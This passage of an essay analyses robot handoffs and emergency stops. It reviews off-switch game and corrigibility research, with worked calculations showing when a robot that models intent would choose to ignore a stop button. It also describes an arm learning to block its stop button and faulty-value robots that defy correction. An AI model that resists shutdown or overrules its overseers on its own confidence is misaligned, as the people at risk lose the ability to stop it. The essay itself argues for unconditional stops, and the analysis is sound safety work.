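This comparison works better for the program that plans the handoff than for the safety layer beneath it. "Bring her the knife" is an incomplete contract because it doesn't specify which end to offer. A limit of 140 newtons, by contrast, only restricts how the robot may carry out other instructions. A robot that knows the shared norm of offering knives handle first can also follow it without guessing this particular worker's purpose, such as what she plans to cut.

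### Same readings, different needs

The argument made by Aristotle, Hart, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield has a more precise version, which isn't answered by saying that designers just need more time and imagination to foresee more cases and write more rules.

A rule assigns an action to each set of sensor readings. If two situations produce the same readings but need different actions, the rule will be wrong in one of them, even if the designer foresaw and fully understood both.

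Suppose the packing-bench robot is holding out an open knife, and its wrist sensor registers a steady pull of 4 newtons. If the worker's fingertip is caught between the handle and one of the gripper's jaws, the gripper should open. If her sleeve snagged on the handle as she reached for the tape, and her forearm is now under the blade, the gripper should hold on. A rule based only on the pull has to respond the same way in both cases.

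How much harm does this cause? Let p be the share of such pulls that come from a trapped finger, H the harm of holding on to the finger, and D the harm of dropping the knife on her forearm. Always holding on causes an average harm of pH per pull, and always opening causes (1 − p)D. The best rule can do no better than the smaller of the two:

L = min(pH, (1 − p)D)

If one pull in five comes from a trapped finger, and dropping the knife is three times as bad as holding on to the finger (H = 1 and D = 3), then always holding on causes an average harm of 0.2 per pull and always opening causes 2.4. Holding on is clearly the better rule, but it leaves every trapped finger trapped. Choosing between the two at random would be worse than holding on, with an average harm of 1.3.

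To do better, the robot needs another reading, and one that is easy to get is the distance between its jaws. If the knife's handle is 20 millimetres thick, the jaws are 20 millimetres apart when a sleeve is snagged, but perhaps 28 when a fingertip is beside the handle. The designer can then write a rule that opens the gripper for a fingertip and keeps it closed for a sleeve.

This rule doesn't require estimating what the worker wants, because a physical measurement can distinguish a trapped finger from a snagged sleeve. The argument therefore shows that a robot sometimes needs more information, but not that it needs an intent model.

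To show that some harms depend on a person's purpose, we need two situations that match in everything the robot can measure about bodies and objects and differ only in what the person means to do. Suppose an elderly man asks a robot for his bottle of heart tablets. He may want to sort them into a weekly pill box, or he may be confused and about to take several at once. He might use the same words and hold out his hand the same way in both cases.

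### Limits that work without foresight

Even here, a rule can be safe without telling the two situations apart. If the robot hands over only the dose that is due, the man can't take too many tablets from it, whatever he intends. Similarly, if the robot carries the knife with the blade retracted, the gripper can open on any steady pull, because a closed knife would do little harm if it fell on the worker's forearm.

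These rules all limit some quantity, such as the number of tablets or the length of exposed blade, just as other rules limit force and speed. The designer only has to find one action that is acceptable in every situation that could have produced the readings, and doesn't have to list those situations. When such an action exists, the same-readings argument is much weaker.

However, these rules make the robot refuse some useful actions. The man can't fill his weekly pill box, and the worker has to slide the blade out herself each time. Crude limits can also exclude the wrong people. A robot that withholds knives from anyone whose head is less than 1.4 metres above the floor will refuse most young children, but also many adults in wheelchairs.

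For a knife at a packing bench, the limit is usually the better choice, because taking an extra second to slide out a blade matters much less than a cut wrist.

Limits on force, speed or dose can't make a handoff safe when every available action, including refusal, could harm someone. Refusing to hand over a knife seldom injures anyone, but refusing to hand over medicine might. A person having a severe allergic reaction can die within minutes without adrenaline, so a robot that waits for a nurse to approve the request may act too late to save him. But a robot that gives an adrenaline injector to anyone who asks will eventually give one to a child who wants to play with it.

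In such a situation, the robot benefits from any evidence about why the person wants the injector, such as swollen lips, a hoarse voice or a laughing friend. This is the best case for an intent model I could build from the argument about rules.

Sometimes no evidence helps, as when a worker's finger is trapped in the robot's gripper while an open knife hangs over her thigh. The designer has to prevent that situation.

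When there is time, the robot can get evidence of the person's purpose by asking, "Do you want today's tablets, or the bottle to fill your pill box?" A fixed rule can trigger this question whenever someone requests the whole bottle, so the robot doesn't need to detect a problem first. But a confused person may give an unreliable answer, so for a whole bottle of heart tablets, the rule could send the question to a relative or a pharmacist instead.

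### What an intent model adds

The same-readings argument also applies to intent models. Like a fixed rule, an intent model turns readings into actions, but it first estimates what the person wants. If two situations give identical readings, the model makes the same estimate, and the robot does the same thing in both.

The model can use cues that simple rules usually leave out, such as gaze, speech and the other objects on the table, and it can use past experience to judge which situation is more likely. In the knife example, this gives a better estimate of p. If trapped fingers are common with thick gloves and rare with bare hands, a robot that can see gloves will make fewer mistakes, though it will still make some.

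Engineers build these models from finite data, which will also leave some situations uncovered. When Tulbure and colleagues asked their robot for a spoon to open a jar, the handover succeeded in only two of five attempts. The robot's 2024 language model often failed to infer how a person would open a jar with a spoon. A newer model would probably handle this request but fail on rarer ones.

Even so, learned models partly address Aristotle's complaint. A designer who relies on written rules has to anticipate each kind of case, or at least set a limit that covers it. Hardly anyone would write a rule about a grandmother's pill case, but the leading models of 2025 recognised the danger in most scenarios of that sort. This is an advantage in a home, where a robot might pick up a practically endless range of things.

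Mistakes in a learned model are harder to find in advance than gaps in written rules. An engineer can read a rule about blades and notice that it doesn't cover broken glass, but she has to test a learned model on examples to find its gaps. Even if a model answered all 319 of the written ASIMOV scenarios correctly, its true error rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, a home robot that faced one such situation a day would make about three mistakes a year.

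A robot can use a learned model to catch dangers that its rules miss, without letting the model cancel the rules. If the model detects a crack in a glass the robot is holding, the robot puts the glass down, although no rule mentions cracked glass. But the robot still follows its rule against handing over a knife blade first, even if the model predicts that the worker would prefer the blade end. The model's mistakes then mostly cause unnecessary refusals, which are tolerable for a glass or a knife but could be fatal when someone needs an adrenaline injector.

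Knowing someone's purpose also doesn't settle whether to help with it. When a four-year-old reaches for the knife, the robot may be sure that she wants to cut up her apple the way her father does, but her parents have to decide whether she may. They might allow it only when one of them is standing beside her. If the robot can recognise a knife, a child and a parent, it can follow that rule without knowing what she plans to do with the apple.

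## Should a robot that models intent ever disregard a stop?

When a robot models intent, a stop command can conflict with its estimate of what the person wants. Suppose the packing-bench robot is halfway across with the knife when the worker presses the stop button, and its model gives a 95% probability that she wants the knife now. The robot could treat the press as a slip and carry on, or as a sign that its model is wrong. A robot that only follows fixed rules never faces this choice, because it has no estimate of intent that could conflict with the stop.

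A robot at a workbench should not be able to disregard an emergency stop. Some of the reasons come from research that began with the question of whether a robot designed to serve a person's interests would leave its off switch alone even if nothing forced it to.

### The off-switch game

A robot that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the robot should instead be unsure what the person values, and treat her use of the switch as information about those values.

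In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. U can be negative. She knows its value, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It acts at once, which is worth U.
- It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
- It tells her what it plans to do and waits. She either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

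If she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as either of their averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

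Suppose that bringing the knife now is worth +10 if the worker is ready for it and −20 if she isn't, and that the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that she is ready. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her response, she accepts the knife if she is ready and stops the robot if she isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

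The robot gains 6 by leaving the decision to her, even though no rule requires it to. But the gain depends on her choice being related to U. If she pressed the button at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the robot is more confident, with a probability of 0.95 that she is ready and 0.05 that she isn't. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Suppose also that she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether or not she is ready. Waiting is then worth

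0.95 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.05 × 20 × ε = 9.5 − 10.5ε

If she never errs, waiting is worth 9.5 and the robot waits. If she errs more than about 9.5% of the time, waiting is worth less than 8.5, and the robot calculates that it is better to act without asking.

The less confident robot in the first example has reason to wait even if she makes mistakes far more often. Waiting is worth 6 − 14ε to that robot, which stays above zero until her error rate reaches 43%. A robot that is completely certain she wants the knife has no reason to wait if she ever makes mistakes.

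The 9.5% threshold also applies after she presses the button. If her error rate is 12%, the press raises the probability that she isn't ready from 5% to 28%, by Bayes' rule. Carrying on is still worth about +1.6 on average, so a robot free to ignore the button would do so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that disregarding a stop is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

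The same arithmetic gives a much worse result at the packing bench. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. The robot's best choice depends on five quantities: the probability that U is positive, the average gain when it is, the average loss when it isn't, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case. The last two distinguish stopping a good handoff from allowing a bad one.

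Suppose the worker stops every bad handoff but also needlessly stops one good handoff in eight. Waiting for her is worth 9.5 × 7/8 = 8.3, which is less than the 8.5 from acting without her, so the robot doesn't wait. It treats her as an unreliable source, even though she would have prevented every injury and a safety engineer would want someone that cautious at the button.

A cut from a knife may deserve a much larger penalty than −20. But if the harm is a hundred times worse and the robot considers it a hundred times less likely, the threshold only falls from 9.5% to 9.1%. These calculations depend mostly on the robot's confidence, which nobody should rely on when the robot may be wrong.

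Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling a fallible person as someone who sometimes tries to get the worst outcome for herself. That is an odd way to model human error, although when there are only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the robot in that model never learns what the person wants.

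In their own version, the person first tells the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better, and the robot estimates her tastes from them. She sometimes picks the option she likes less, especially when she likes both about equally. They proved that if she is fallible, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers to her. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it, because whether an uncertain robot defers depends on the model's parameters.

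Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. When it kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. It sometimes deferred with each of three methods that tracked the remaining uncertainty. This is a good argument against robots that can't represent their own uncertainty. However, they count every failure to defer as disabling the off switch, and a real robot with a separate stop circuit couldn't disable it.

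The original game also has no penalty for waiting, but waiting takes time in a handoff. If asking the worker subtracts 1.5 on the scale above, the confident robot acts without asking her, even if she never makes a mistake, because 9.5 − 1.5 is less than 8.5.

A designer might try to fix this by making the robot less sure of what the person wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. They also note that their model covers only a single decision and treats the person as the robot's only source of information. A robot that could also learn what the person wants from a camera might have a reason to disable the switch, look at the evidence, and decide for itself.

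### When should a robot follow orders?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies orders in general. In its model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot uses them to infer what she values. It can then follow her latest order or take the action it estimates she would value most. If she sometimes gives orders that go against her own interests, a robot with a correct model can serve her better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

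"Should Robots Be Obedient?" gives the example of a self-driving car, which should certainly let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

The benefit of disobedience depends on the robot's model of what the person wants. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions, each with ten features. When the model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases a blindly obedient robot would have served the person better. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and caused no lasting harm.

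A missing feature could cause trouble in a handoff. Suppose the robot tracks its speed, its distance from the worker and which tool it is carrying, but not whether the blade is open. The worker stops it whenever the blade is open. In the robot's data, she stops some handoffs and accepts others that are identical, so her stops look like random errors. The more often she stops the robot for this good reason, the less weight it gives to her stops.

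Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have done the same based on its model. If the orders and the model's predictions often differ, the robot keeps obeying. The trial period improved results in simulations where the model lacked features. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough.

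AI models have become far better at working out what people want since 2017, so robots may soon be able to judge when to decline orders such as which tool to bring. But declining a stop is very different, because the robot keeps moving, whereas a robot that refuses a four-year-old's request for a knife leaves the knife where it is.

### When the robot has the wrong values

The robot in the off-switch game is unsure what the person values, but the truth is always among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programming error rules the truth out. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals from her behaviour.)

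Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The faulty robot is still uncertain about the action's value, but it could only learn from a stop whether the action is good or very good.

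In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game, more than the person can gain, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding a stop button that the robot may obey or ignore doesn't help. But if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the robot starts the risky one. The payoff is then 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, an average of 0.95.

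The hard-coded stop fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey considered changing the robot's rewards to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down makes every robot shut down, including those that work properly. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button has some drawback for the robot, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

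A robot arm could learn to obstruct its stop button without planning to. Suppose a designer trains the arm by trial and error and rewards it for completed deliveries. The training might favour paths on which the arm blocks the worker's way to the button, because she then interrupts fewer deliveries. Mounting the button where the arm can't block it solves that particular problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who found that certain learning methods can reach the best policy as if nobody had ever interrupted the robot.

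Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, and Soares and colleagues set out five criteria for this in 2015. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five in every situation the paper considers, including those where the system can tamper with its own reward. It proposes several separate rewards in a strict order of priority. If the robot adds all its rewards into one total, it will ignore a stop when obeying earns 1,000 points and finishing the task earns 1,001. With a strict order, the robot compares its options on safety first and considers the task only to choose between options that are equally safe.

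### Keeping the stop outside the robot's reasoning

Industrial robots avoid the problem of incentives because an emergency stop "overrides any other robot control", according to *What is an emergency stop?*, a page in an ABB robot manual. The circuit doesn't estimate whether the person was right to press the button, so the robot stops whether its task software puts the probability that she wants the knife at 95% or 100%. Someone then has to carry out a recovery procedure before the robot can return to normal operation.

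Carey similarly recommends that AI systems have a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. People need a shutdown button when the other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having the right values.

The danger of making a stop depend on the intent model is especially clear in a handoff. Suppose the model misclassifies a worker's reach for the tape as a reach for the knife, so the arm brings the blade toward her. If the same model also determined whether the robot obeyed her stop, that decision would rely on the same mistaken estimate, and the robot would be most likely to disregard her when she most needed it to stop.

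A needless stop usually does little harm compared with ignoring a real emergency. Suppose workers press the button 100 times a year, 90 of them needlessly, and each stop halts work for two minutes. A robot that could tell needless stops from real ones with 95% accuracy would save just under three hours a year, but it would also ignore an average of one real emergency every two years.

Microsoft takes a similar view of its own AI models. In September 2026, it opened Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to public consultation. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft would guide the development of models from 2027.

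The rule about hidden reasoning matters for stops too, because a person can judge a robot's plan only if she knows what it is. A display showing "bringing knife, blade open" would probably help the worker make fewer mistakes with the stop button.

A code of conduct is weaker protection than a relay that cuts the power, though, because a model has to learn to accept shutdown and may learn it imperfectly. The relay works whatever the model has learned, so a robot that ran on one of Microsoft's models would still need one.

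### Mistaken and malicious stops

Always obeying a stop has drawbacks, and they're larger outside the factory. A toddler in a kitchen may press the button because it's red. A confused patient may stop the robot bringing her medication, and someone who wants to cause trouble could stop every robot in a hospital.

The models above are of little help with malicious stops. Both Milli et al. and Hadfield-Menell et al. assume that the robot works for the person giving the order and that, at worst, she misjudges her own interests. Someone who stops a robot to hurt a third person doesn't fit those assumptions.

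Designers can deal with part of the problem by controlling who can send a stop. Robots should accept stop commands over a network only from authorised senders, because otherwise an attacker could halt a whole fleet remotely. A physical button has to work for everybody, because the only person who sees a trapped hand may be a visitor. If a visitor keeps pressing it for fun, staff can ask them to leave, which is better than having the robot decide whose stops are serious.

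The hardest case is a delivery that someone's life depends on. Suppose a robot is carrying an adrenaline injector to a man with a severe allergic reaction, and a child presses the stop button when the robot is 3 metres from him. If the robot is right about the man's need and the child's intent, carrying on would be better.

But the designer is choosing for every occasion that the robot will classify in the same way, including some in which the child pressed the button because her brother's arm was caught in the machine. A better solution is to let the man get the injector from a robot that has stopped. The robot could carry it in an open tray, so that anybody nearby can take it, and the building could keep another injector on the wall. This wouldn't help a man who was alone with the child and couldn't walk, and for him an unconditional stop could be fatal. I think designers should accept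 that risk, because a robot that is allowed to overrule a stop would endanger people wherever it worked.

This dilemma rarely arises in ordinary handoffs, because someone who wants the object is nearly always close by and can take it from the stationary robot or fetch it themselves.

### Choosing how to stop

Some stops cause harm, for example by leaving a hand pinned under the robot's arm or by cutting power to a humanoid that needs it to stay upright. These cases are a reason to stop more safely, but they don't justify carrying on with the task.

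Existing robots already allow a choice of this kind. The emergency stop on the robot in the ABB manual cuts power immediately (category 0) by default. An integrator can change this to a controlled stop (category 1), which the manual recommends because it causes less wear. The robot stops either way, and the integrator chooses the method before anybody presses the button.

A robot that responds to a stop by lowering the knife onto a clear part of the bench and then standing still has obeyed, while one that finishes the delivery first because the worker obviously wanted the knife has not. An observer might not be able to tell these apart for the first half-second, so the designer has to limit in advance how long the robot may take to stop and how far it may move, for example to one second and 20 centimetres. If the robot can't put the knife down within those limits, it halts where it is. The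 choice between putting the knife down and halting in place can depend on where the worker's hands are, but not on whether the robot judges the stop to be right.

An intent model can help the robot choose between approved ways of stopping, such as the direction in which a humanoid lowers itself. The model can also trigger extra stops, such as when a person looks alarmed but hasn't touched the stop button. But it can't cancel a stop or restart the robot after one.

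Spoken commands need some interpretation. "Hold on" could mean that the robot should wait or that it should keep its grip. The robot can do both by standing still with its gripper closed, then ask what the person meant.

Once the robot has stopped, it can treat the stop as evidence, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose. With the 12% error rate in the earlier example, one press raised the probability that the handoff was a bad idea from 5% to 28%. That's high enough for the robot to ask the worker whether she still wants the knife before offering it again. If she stops the same delivery three times, and her mistakes are independent of each other, the probability rises to 95%, and the robot should put the knife back in the rack and report that something is wrong with its model, such as a missing feature for open blades.
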